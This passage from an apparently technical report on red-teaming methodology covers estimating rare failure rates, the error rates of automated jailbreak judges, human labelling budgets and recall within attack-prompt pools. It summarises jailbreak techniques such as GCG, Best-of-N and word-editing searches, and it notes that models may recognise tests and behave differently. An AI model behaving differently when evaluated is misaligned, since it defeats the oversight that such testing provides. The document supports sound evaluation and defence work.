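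Direct sampling takes many queries when failures are very rare, because the number needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. Three methods from 2026 try to reduce that number. Two estimate how often a given prompt produces a failure when the model answers it many times, and the third estimates how often failures occur across a range of prompts.

#### Weighted ensemble sampling

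Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) borrow a technique from physical simulation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their program writes many responses to one prompt in parallel and pauses at intervals to group similar ones. It then copies responses from groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same.

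For example, suppose eight partial responses each have a weight of 1/8. Seven look harmless and one seems to be turning harmful. The program can continue with four of the harmless-looking responses, now weighted 7/32 each, and four copies of the suspicious one, weighted 1/32 each. If one of those copies becomes harmful, it adds 1/32 to the estimated failure rate. The method thus explores more continuations of suspicious responses without overstating how common those responses are. The estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, but poor groups make individual estimates less precise.

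The savings so far are modest. In a test with a very small story-writing model, about 1.2 in 100,000 continuations of one prompt were toxic. The two best versions of the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. A third version gave no saving, and another that grouped responses only by toxicity score did worse than direct sampling. Even for the best version, the estimates' spread across runs of 14,336 samples was larger than the average estimate.

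Liu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples for each estimate. They estimated failure rates of 2.2% for a disinformation prompt, 3.2% for hate and harassment and 0.31% for illegal goods. Reference rates from 10,000 direct samples were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%.

The better versions need the model's internal activations, so an outside tester can't use them on a closed model. The version that uses only scores needs no internal data, but the tester must be able to pause a response and continue it in several ways.

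Red teams can still use the samples if they later broaden their definition of harm. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the best versions' estimates stayed within about 3% of the reference. The errors of two other methods, which steer the model towards a particular kind of failure, rose to around 60%.

#### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that makes failures common, measures them and uses the result to estimate the original rate. The method compares versions of a model from before and after some safety training. For every possible next word, it calculates how much the training changed the log-probability. It then reverses that change and continues in the same direction past the earlier version, which produces an artificial model that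 fails often.

Let α = −1 stand for the trained model, α = 0 for the earlier version and higher values for stronger reversal. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate P rises in a straight line with α, so

P(−1) = P(α*) × e^(−s(α* + 1)),

where α* is the setting at which the team measures failures and s is the slope of the line. The word probabilities of the failed responses supply the slope, so the team has to label responses at only one setting. To choose that setting, the program scans other values of α without labelling anything.

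In one example, the model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At α* = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 responses, or 12%. With a slope of 1.7, this would imply a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 for the trained model. But if the true slope were 10% higher, the rate would be about 2.5 times lower, because the calculation extrapolates so far from α*.

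Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The worst were about eight times too low and five times too high. On the simpler tasks, each case took about 1,000 labelled responses and 2,600 unlabelled ones, while direct measurement at the lowest rates can take hundreds of thousands of responses. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code that a program could check, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on long harmful answers.

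The method needs the full next-word probabilities from both versions of the model. The developer can get these, as can anyone if both versions are open, but a tester who can only send prompts can't.

#### Behavioural tails

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses. RareTrap uses a second, freely available model to turn random numbers into prompts, so the failure rate is defined over a fixed distribution of prompts.

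RareTrap reaches rare failures in stages. It runs 1,000 prompts, scores the severity of each response and keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe responses. It then makes small changes to those prompts to produce 900 more, accepting a change only if the response stays above the severity cutoff for that top tenth. Each stage therefore represents the most severe tenth of the one before. If 331 of the 1,000 prompts in the third stage count as failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%.

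The researchers looked for very long and repetitive responses, not harmful content. Using 3,700 queries, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, wrote at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for about 3.4 in 10,000 prompts. Sampling 3,700 random prompts would have produced about one such response, too few for a useful estimate. RareTrap's average estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where the researchers compared them.

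This method would be harder to apply to refusals than to response length. A response can be 2,000 or 8,000 tokens long, so the method can measure which prompts are getting closer to 20,000. But if a judge gives every refusal the same score, the method cannot pick out the most severe tenth to keep. The researchers warn that tied scores can bias the estimate.

Using a different model to generate the prompts also changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers therefore present the rates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as predictions of how often users will see a failure.

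#### What a rate can do for the example pool

The first two methods study one prompt at a time, so running them on all 50,000 prompts would take far more work than the search. They are more useful after the search, when a team has a few worrying prompts that rarely cause a failure. If a prompt causes a failure once in 100,000 tries, direct sampling would need about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

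A failure rate for the whole pool could also give recall, because the rate times 50,000 is the total number of hits. But the estimate would have to be precise. Suppose a team had found 80 hits and estimated a total of 100, but that estimate could be off by a factor of three either way. The true total could then be anywhere from 80 to 300, and recall anywhere from 27% to 100%.

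## What happens when the judge is wrong?

The calculations so far have assumed that the judge labels every response correctly. Suppose instead that it flags 90% of harmful responses and mistakenly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the team ran all 50,000 prompts in the example pool, the judge would flag 90 of the 100 true hits and 499 of the 49,900 harmless prompts. Only 15% of the 589 flagged prompts would be true hits, because the pool has 499 harmless prompts for every hit.

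In general, let s be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, f the share of harmless responses that it flags, and π the share of all responses that are harmful. Then

precision = sπ ÷ (sπ + f(1 − π)).

On a test set in which half the responses were harmful, the same judge would have 99% precision. To reach even 50% precision in the example pool, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.18%.

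*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching judges flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. At those rates, if 5% of attempts succeed, about six in seven reported jailbreaks are false.

A good ranking raises precision because more of the prompts the team runs are true hits. In the earlier extrapolation, the first 1,000 queries included 31 true hits. The judge would flag 28 of those and about 10 harmless prompts, a precision of 74%. After 15,900 queries and 80 true hits, it would have flagged 72 true hits and 158 harmless prompts, lowering precision to 31%. These figures assume that the false alarms don't disturb the ranking.

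### Eight judges on the same responses

A judge's false-alarm rate may be higher than 1%. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a GPT-4 judge with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. The judge missed 13.2% of the harmful responses and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. In the example pool, those rates would produce about 87 true hits and 2,400 false ones.

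In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of judges. They first reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judging model.

They then applied eight judges from these papers to the same 2,080 responses from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two older models. Half of the responses were to requests altered by GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters. One of the researchers labelled those 1,040 responses by hand and counted 48 as harmful. The last column below applies each judge's error rates to the example pool.

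| Judge | Harmful responses missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Precision in the test | Precision in the example pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 16% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 76% | 12% |
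| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 63% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 83% | 17% |

The judge assumed for the example is therefore about as good as the best of these eight.

The choice of judge also changed which model looked safer. By the human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, a difference that chance could easily explain. Llama-3 looked safer under the HarmBench classifier, which put the rates at 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, but less safe under OpenAI Moderation, which put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the difference under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 harmful Llama-3 responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 32 Llama-3 refusals, mostly of requests about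 bombs and other weapons.

These labels come from one person, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. Newer judges also disagree with each other. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five current models judge the same 6,840 attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the attempts harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% harmful.

### What the AIRBench check can show

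Broadwater and Broadwater checked the judge used for their AIRBench results on 200 responses, 100 from each target model. One of them labelled the responses without seeing the judge's labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.0% of responses, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.598. Measured against that author's labels, the judge had a precision of 81.1% and caught 76.0% of the failures.

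The human had labelled 96 of the 200 responses in the sample as failures, but in the full runs the judge flagged only 7.5% of responses from Qwen and 0.63% from Gemma. Precision measured where failures are common is a poor guide to precision where they are rare. The judge's false-alarm rate in the sample doesn't apply to the full runs either. It wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 harmless responses in the sample, or 16%, but it flagged fewer than 1% of all Gemma responses, so the sample must have contained unusually difficult cases.

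The judge gave all 17 false alarms the same label, "non_refusal", which it used when the target hadn't properly declined a harmful task. The 12 responses it labelled "harmful" were all failures. A team with this judge could use its human labels on the "non_refusal" responses.

### A ranker that learns the judge's mistakes

False alarms affect the search from the start. In a random search of the example pool, the first flag comes after about 85 queries on average, and the first true hit after 495. That first flag is false 85% of the time, so a team that used the flagged prompt as a seed without reading the response would probably begin by looking for prompts similar to a harmless one.

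False alarms tend to cluster, so the ranker can learn a consistent but wrong pattern from them. If they fell on prompts at random, they would only slow its learning. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) audited a small judge model and found that almost everything it flagged on the 20 prompts hardest to jailbreak was harmless. Suppose 200 of the 499 false hits in the example pool are refusals that mention a weapon. They would form a larger group than any real kind of harm, and CAL would move similar prompts to the top of the ranking. The gain curve would then rise steeply even though the search was finding almost no real failures.

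Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) saw an extreme version of this in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. They trained a model to write prompts that would make GPT-3 produce false statements, using a classifier's verdicts as the reward. When the classifier had been trained on an existing set of true and false claims, the share of responses it flagged as false rose from 61% to 95%, but the responses showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. A classifier trained on human labels of GPT-3's own statements, with a third category for "neither", worked better and led to responses resembling political misinformation. A fixed pool of prompts reduces the problem because the search can't write new ones to exploit the judge, but the ranker still learns from a judge's verdicts.

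Repeated tries add false hits. If each harmless response has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, five tries per prompt would flag 4.9% of the harmless prompts, or about 2,400 in the example pool. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that sends many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps any response that the judge flags. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. That helps less when the judge keeps making the same mistake on the same prompt.

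The paper's title refers to judges' accuracy on a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, all of which another judge had flagged. Judges that score near chance on these cases may still do better than chance on ordinary refusals.

### Harms that the judge can't see

Each hit the judge misses reduces the count by one and also lowers the ranker's scores for similar prompts. If the judge misses one hit in ten at random, the other nine largely make up for the lower scores, but the damage is much greater when the misses share a cause.

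In the version of the example pool with 11 kinds of harm, 70 hits use one jailbreak template. Suppose this template makes the target answer in a code that the judge can't read. The judge labels all 70 responses harmless, and the ranker learns to avoid the template. If the search then finds 24 of the other 30 hits, its recall is 80% measured against the judge's labels, but its true recall is 24%, because the pool contains 100 hits.

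*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found such a blind spot in every general-purpose language model it tested as a judge. Changing how a harmful response was presented, without removing the harm, could fool each of them. A dedicated classifier was hardly affected, but dedicated classifiers have gaps too. The HarmBench classifier, for example, misses some misinformation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) had to leave one of its twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in its evaluator.

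The judge's labels alone cannot reveal these misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a customer-transaction agent and flagged nothing in one batch. A flag rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true failure rate unless people check some of the responses.

### One false hit in the sample

The QBCB rule stops the search once it has reached all 14 hits in a random sample. Suppose 13 are real and one is a harmless prompt that the judge flagged by mistake. A good ranker is unlikely to put that prompt near the top. If its place among the harmless prompts is random, the search must run to about position 25,000 on average to reach it, and beyond position 45,000 one time in ten. The better the ranker is at recognizing harmless prompts like this one, the later the search stops.

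With the example's judge, the team would collect 14 flagged prompts after only about 1,200 random queries, but on average 12 of those flags would be false. If the ranker scattered those 12 prompts at random, the search would reach the last of them at about position 46,000.

A ranker that had learned to find false hits would let the search stop sooner, but the guarantee would then be nearly worthless. It covers only 80% of the 589 prompts that the judge would flag, so the search could miss 117 of them, including all 90 true hits.

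A person can remove the judge's false positives by reading every flagged response in the sample. Finding 14 of the 90 hits that the judge can detect then takes about 7,700 random queries and about 91 human labels. With a perfect judge, finding 14 hits would take about 6,900 queries. The guarantee then covers 80% of the 90 detectable hits, or 72% of all 100.

### Correcting the count

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true number of hits without knowing which prompts they are. The share of prompts that the judge flags is

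p = sπ + f(1 − π).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for π, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978:

π = (p − f) ÷ (s − f).

In the example, p is 589 ÷ 50,000, or 1.178%. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.89 gives 0.2%, or 100 hits.

The answer is correct only because f is exactly 1%. If the team believed f was 0.9%, it would estimate 156 hits, and at 1.1% it would estimate 44. To measure a 1% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when s − f is small, as it is for a weak judge. Here the judge is strong, but the correction still fails because almost all the flags are false alarms.

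The formula can also give impossible results. Measured against human labels, the evaluator in Maple and colleagues' benchmark missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. It flagged only 18.65% of responses across the benchmark's attacks, so the formula gives a harmful share of about −42%. The human-labelled responses came from different prompts and partly different models, so the evaluator's error rates must have differed between the two sets.

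Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can distort comparisons between targets when it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. In their example, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the systems' measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A judge's error rates measured on an earlier model may therefore be wrong for the current one.

Another estimator, PPI++, starts from the hit rate in a random sample that people have labelled and uses the judge only to adjust it:

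π = (human rate in sample) + λ × (judge's rate in pool − judge's rate in sample).

The factor λ sets how much the judge's labels count. This adjustment doesn't rely on separately measured error rates, but the random sample will contain few hits. With the example's judge, the adjustment could reduce the variance of the estimate by at most about 14%, because a flag is weak evidence of harm.

### Where to spend human labels

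Since the formulas can't identify the true hits, people have to read responses. It is cheaper to read the flagged ones first.

| Task in the example pool | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Check every flag in a ranked search of 15,900 prompts | 230 |
| Check flags in a random sample until 14 are true hits | 91 |
| Check every flag after running the whole pool | 589 |
| Show with 95% confidence that the judge caught at least 80% of hits | 6,000 unflagged responses, plus the 589 flags |

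The ranked search finds 72 confirmed hits using 230 human labels, or about one hit for every three labels. Running the whole pool finds one hit for every six or seven labels, so ranking reduces human labeling as well as queries. Checking the judge's flags as they arrive also keeps false hits out of the ranker's training data.

The last row takes many labels because missed hits are so rare. After checking the flags, the team has 90 confirmed hits. To show that the judge caught at least 80%, the team must rule out 23 or more hits among the 49,411 unflagged responses. That requires a random sample of about 6,000 with no hits. If the unflagged responses contain ten hits, such a sample has only a 27% chance of including none of them. Teams that can't label that many responses will have to accept a weaker claim about what the judge misses.

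A second judge can help people choose which unflagged responses to read. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, all eight judges agreed that 918 of the 1,040 responses were harmless. Reading the other 122 would have found at least 39 of the 48 harmful ones. Responses chosen this way are not a random sample, so reading them can uncover harmful responses the first judge missed but can't support a statistical guarantee.

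Using a second judge to confirm flags is riskier because real judges share weaknesses. Requiring two judges with the example's error rates to agree would leave 81 true hits and only about five false ones, but this assumes that their mistakes are independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that every other judge had got wrong. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously on verdicts that human labels contradicted.

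### Searching with a cheap judge and an expensive one

A team can also plan both kinds of label together. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett, 2021) studies a search with two sources of labels, one cheap and unreliable, the other expensive and accurate. A find counts only if the expensive source confirms it. For a red team, the cheap source would be an automated judge and the expensive one a person.

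Their method extends the efficient nonmyopic search described earlier. It first lists the items that it would send for expensive labels if it had to choose now. A cheap label is useful only if it could move a new item onto that list. For item x, its value is

v(x) = E[max(P(hit | cheap label) − p*, 0)],

where p* is the lowest probability on the list and the average runs over the two labels that the cheap source might return.

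Suppose p* is 30%. If a prompt has a 5% chance of being a hit, a flag from the example's judge would raise that chance to 83%. The judge has a 5.45% chance of flagging it, so the judge's label is worth 0.0545 × (0.83 − 0.30), or about 0.029. An average prompt in the pool has a 0.2% chance of being a hit, and a flag would raise that to only 15%. This is still below p*, so the prompt wouldn't make the list, and the judge's label has no value by this measure.

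In simulated drug searches with 300 expensive tests each, the single-source method found 218 active compounds on average. With five cheap labels for each expensive one, the new method found 250. In those runs, 10% of the cheap source's positive labels were wrong. When 30% were wrong, the new method found 230 compounds and the single-source method found 213, while two simpler ways of using the cheap labels did worse than ignoring them.

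Even that noisier source was much more reliable than the example's judge, which is wrong in 85% of its flags when responses are taken in random order. The simulated errors were also random, so there was no shared mistake for the search to learn. The costs differ too, because a person can only label a response that the target has already produced, and by then running the judge adds little expense. A red team would therefore normally run the judge on every response and use the planning method only to choose which ones a person reads.

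### When competent people disagree

Human labels are also imperfect. Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers label the same 40 responses. The reviewers' agreement score was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 on whether a response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. Either of these could make a response a violation, so reviewers could reach the same verdict for different reasons. One person labelled the rest of the 859 responses.

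Agreement can be much lower. Two workers labelled each of the 20,000 GPT-3 statements in Casper and colleagues' study as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge or neither. They chose the same label for 60.5%. For 11.7%, one chose true and the other false.

Some disagreements come from gaps in knowledge. Wan and colleagues point out that a programmer can tell whether malicious code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A reviewer with the right expertise can settle such cases.

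Other disagreements are about what should count as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues counted fake news as harmful only if it was plausible enough to cause harm, but a response to a hacking request could count even if its instructions didn't work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any response that showed an intent to comply. Both rules are defensible, and collecting more labels won't settle which one to use.

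Company policies also leave room for disagreement. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from another study that were written to violate rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly wouldn't, and that the other seven were borderline.

A team can have two people label each flagged response independently and report both the hits they agree on and the disputed ones. Suppose reviewers would dispute 30 of the 100 hits in the example pool. A search that found 80 hits would have found between 50 and 70 of the 70 undisputed ones, so its recall could be anywhere from 71% to 100% if only undisputed hits count. Under this stricter definition, finding the 14 hits needed for the guarantee by random sampling would take about 9,900 queries instead of 6,900. The team has to choose the definition before it draws the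 sample, because a sample of hits under one definition can't be used to certify recall under another.

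## What does recall within a pool say about harms outside it?

Recall is the share of all relevant items that a search finds. In document review, those items belong to an actual collection. If a search has found 95% of the relevant emails on a company's servers, the other 5% are on the same servers, and emails stored elsewhere don't count. A pool of attack prompts contains only the prompts that somebody happened to write or generate, which are a fraction of those a user or an attacker could send. A team could therefore find 95% of the hits in its pool even if most of the prompts that would make the model fail have never been in any pool.

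Lawyers can create a similar problem by narrowing the pool too much. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn about keyword culling, which means discarding every document that lacks certain search terms before the review begins. If the keywords catch 70% of the relevant documents, the ranked search finds 70% of those, and the reviewers recognize 70% of what they then read, the team ends up with 34% of the relevant documents (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even though the ranked search has 70% recall within the pool it searched. Grossman and Cormack recommend checking the result with a sample that includes discarded documents.

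A red team's pool is like a document collection after culling, except that the team can't sample the missing prompts because nobody has written them. To define the share of all harmful prompts that its pool contains, the team would also have to specify how likely each possible prompt is, and attackers don't choose prompts at random.

The legal standard for document review is also lower than the one red-teaming needs, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and that prompt can come from anywhere. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that US federal rules require a reasonable search in proportion to the case, not a perfect one, and that no fixed recall figure makes a review complete.

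### Changing a few words

The clearest evidence of how much can lie just outside a pool comes from a second version of Lee and colleagues' search, which edits prompts before sending them. One Gaussian process estimates how high each pool prompt could score after editing, and the program uses these estimates to pick a promising prompt. A language model then proposes replacements for individual words, and a second Gaussian process chooses among the edited versions.

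The table compares this with the adaptive search that only selects prompts. Each search used 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B. The estimated number of hits in each pool comes from the hit rate under random selection.

| Pool | Hits in the pool (estimate) | Hit rate, selecting | Hit rate, editing | Hits found by editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom questions | 8,000 | 10.3% | 39.1% | 7,820 |
| OPT-66B questions | 21,000 | 11.4% | 70.8% | 14,160 |
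| ConvAI2 | 1,280 | 4.3% | 44.0% | 8,800 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 1,760 | 7.0% | 41.3% | 8,260 |
| BAD | 15,900 | 50.2% | 65.2% | 13,040 |

On ConvAI2, a search of the pool with 100% recall would have found about 1,280 hits. The editing search found nearly seven times as many, all within a few word changes of prompts in the pool.

Some of these hits may reflect the judge's scoring more than the chatbot's behavior. The judge also scored the prompt, so an edit that made it more offensive could turn a miss into a hit. Editing's advantage shrank but remained large when Lee and colleagues filtered out offensive prompts, including edited ones. When both searches used offensiveness scores, editing raised the hit rate from 6.4% to 15.6% on the Bloom questions and from 3.4% to 21.2% on ConvAI2. The editing search found 4,240 hits on ConvAI2, although the filtered pool contained fewer than about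 1,000.

This 2023 study tested chatbots that were easy to provoke, and editing a few words may be less effective against current models. But there are so many possible edits that even a tiny success rate would matter. If each word in a 15-word prompt has 20 possible substitutes, changing up to three words gives about 3.7 million versions. Doing the same to all 50,000 prompts in the example pool gives about 180 billion. If one in a million of those worked, there would be about 180,000 hits, compared with 100 in the pool itself.

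### When does a pool represent something larger?

A pool can support a wider claim if it is a random sample from a source the team can describe, such as one generator with fixed settings. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the broader set of similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider margin of error because a different draw of questions would have given a different score.

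Suppose a generator wrote each of the 50,000 prompts in the example pool independently, and the team ran them all and found 100 hits. The team could say with 95% confidence that between 0.16% and 0.24% of the generator's prompts succeed. That rate would also apply to the generator's next 50,000 prompts, but the team's 100% recall would not. The next batch would contain about 100 hits the team hadn't seen, so its recall over both batches would be about 50%.

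Rare kinds of harm may be missing from the pool. If a kind appears once in every 50,000 prompts that the generator writes, there is a 37% chance that a pool of this size doesn't contain it. A bigger pool would lower that chance, but it wouldn't include harms that the generator never writes about. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that attackers, whether human or automated, can't see harms outside the developers' predefined set if they work within that set. In a test of a current open-weight model, non-English prompts exposed harms that English benchmarks missed. A team could reach 100% recall on an English pool and find none of those harms. Gaikwad proposes bringing in evaluators who will use the model in different settings from its developers.

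### Generating prompts instead of selecting them

Many red-teaming tools generate new prompts as they run instead of searching a fixed pool. These tools can find harms that no existing pool contains, but their recall can't be calculated because there is no fixed total of failures to divide by.

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to attack another, using a classifier's verdicts as the reward. Such attackers tend to settle on one easy weakness, as Perez and colleagues found with the word "invisible". So Yun and colleagues periodically train the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far. They also reset the attacker, which then has to look for the target's remaining weaknesses. The variety of the attacker's prompts stopped growing after about five rounds.

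The Active Attacks paper compares its method, which periodically repairs the target model, with a similar attacker whose target never changes. A model trained to refuse the ordinary attacker's prompts still failed on 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks. A model trained to refuse the Active Attacks prompts failed on only 0.07% of the ordinary attacker's. The repairs added about 6% to the training time.

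This kind of cross-test reveals some of what a search missed. A team with only the ordinary attacker would not have known about the weaknesses behind that 31.28%. A third attacker might find more, because the first two started from the same small language model and learned from the same classifier, so training didn't steer either one toward harms that the classifier doesn't recognize.

Yun and colleagues can count successful prompts and the categories of harm they cover. They chose categories because a measure based on embeddings had rated sets of prompts as varied even when most of the prompts concerned the same type of harm. They can't calculate recall, because the attacker could keep writing prompts indefinitely and each repair changes which prompts work.

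In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) build each prompt by combining a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic from a fixed list. Their system samples these components evenly at first, then favours those that have succeeded. After collecting 4,000 samples, it repairs both the target, a small open model, and the reward model that scores the target's answers during training.

ARES exposed failures at a rate of 63.5% in the first round and 4.3% in a second round, after the repair. These figures may include cases in which only the reward model failed, so they aren't quite hit rates. Part of the improvement carried over to prompts from elsewhere. On HarmBench, a public benchmark, the share of responses that weren't completely safe fell from 25% to 5%.

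The drop from 63.5% to 4.3% covers only prompts that ARES writes, so it doesn't mean the model lost 93% of its weaknesses. If a harm isn't on the list of topics, ARES is unlikely to find it in either round. Liang and colleagues say the system covers only single exchanges in text and may miss rare harms. It also isn't designed to test jailbreaks that add an optimized string of characters. A team can count how many of the listed topics and tactics it has tried, which is a useful record of coverage but doesn't measure recall.

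The remaining failures also more often involved complex reasoning, or requests where people could disagree about whether an answer was harmful. A second round at 4.3% is therefore partly a search for different kinds of failure, and the first round's hits may be poor training examples for a ranker.

### When the pool grows

Document reviewers sometimes receive new files mid-review. A 2014 trade article, Law Journal Newsletters' *New Capabilities Allow More TAR Use In e-Discovery Tasks*, listed "rolling collections" among the things that newer review tools could handle. The program can easily score new files and rank them among the old ones, but recall is harder to measure because the total number of relevant files may have changed.

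Suppose the red team has found 80 of the 100 hits in the example pool. It then adds 10,000 variations on those 80 to the pool, and 300 of the variations would work. Before the team runs any of them, its recall over the enlarged pool drops to 80 ÷ 400, or 20%. If it runs all 10,000, recall rises to 380 ÷ 400, or 95%. This is higher than the original 80% only because the team added prompts that resemble the ones it had already found. It is still missing the same 20 hits, which may include whole kinds of harm.

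The simplest solution is to freeze the original pool and report its recall separately. The variations can form a second pool with its own random sample. With 300 hits among 10,000 prompts, finding 14 of them at random would take only about 465 queries on average. If recall is at least 80% in each pool with 95% confidence, the team can claim at least 80% recall over both with at least 90% confidence.

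### When the model changes

Developers normally repair the failures they find, and a repair makes the old labels out of date. If the developer trains the target to refuse the 80 known hits, some of the 20 missed ones may stop working too, and prompts that the old model refused may now succeed. The recall guarantee therefore applies only to the old model.

The old labels can still provide a starting order for the next search, but that order may not suit the changed target, as with the old ranking in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling*. The ranker should therefore use the old score as one feature and train only on labels from the new model.

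The team also needs a new random sample. The search found all 14 hits in the old sample before it stopped, so the developer will have trained the target on all of them, but not on the 20 hits the search missed. Rerunning the old sample would therefore make the repair look more complete than it is.

A new sample will often take longer to collect, because a successful repair makes hits rarer. With 20 hits left in the pool instead of 100, collecting the sample would take about 33,300 random queries instead of 6,900.

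### What can the team claim?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". Red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. Their results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. Some researchers question whether red-teaming results are reproducible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists missed vulnerabilities among the problems with red-teaming, and says that systems of several interacting agents are particularly difficult to test.

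CAL can help when resources are limited, because reviewing items in a better order finds more hits on the same budget. A frozen pool makes the work easier to repeat. Neither gives the team more access to the model or helps if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently than it would in normal use. Bengio and colleagues say this behavior is becoming more common.

A careful report on the example pool would therefore say what the team searched before it said how much it found. For instance:

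> We searched a fixed pool of 50,000 single-turn attack prompts in English, all from one generator. We sent each selected prompt once to one version of the model with its standard system prompt. We counted a response as a hit if our automated judge flagged it and a person confirmed that it broke our written policy. With 95% confidence, we found at least 80% of the hits that one pass through this pool would have produced. We did not measure failures on other prompts, failures that appear only after repeated tries, or harmful responses that the judge did not flag.

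The team could also report how many kinds of harm it found and the results of any tests with prompts from another source. It shouldn't shorten the claim to "we found 80% of the model's failures".

If the search finds nothing, the team can't report recall, because recall is undefined if the pool has no hits and zero if the search missed a few. The team can still report how many prompts it ran and, if it chose some of them at random, an upper limit on the share of prompts in the pool that would succeed.

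## How could the claim be tested fairly?

Researchers can measure recall exactly only if they know every hit in the pool. To find them all, they would send every prompt to the target and judge every response before any search begins. They would then run each search method against the stored results instead of the live model. This takes far more queries than a real search, but the researchers need to run them only once to test any number of methods. Document review offers a good model for such a test.

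### The TREC Total Recall Track

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST organizes, runs shared tests for search programs. In 2015 and 2016 it included a Total Recall Track for methods that try to find, in the words of NIST's *Overview*, "as close as practicable to 100%" of the relevant documents. Grossman and colleagues describe how the 2016 test worked:

1. The program downloads the documents and a short topic title from a web server.
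2. It submits the document it considers most likely to be relevant.
3. The server immediately returns the stored label for that document, in place of a human reviewer.
4. The program uses the label to choose its next document.
5. At some point the program "calls its shot", which means it declares that it would stop here.

The program could continue after step 5, so the organizers got both a full gain curve and a stopping point chosen without hindsight. NIST's *Proceedings* lists three such declared stopping points for 2015, for 70% recall, 80% recall and a "reasonable" result.

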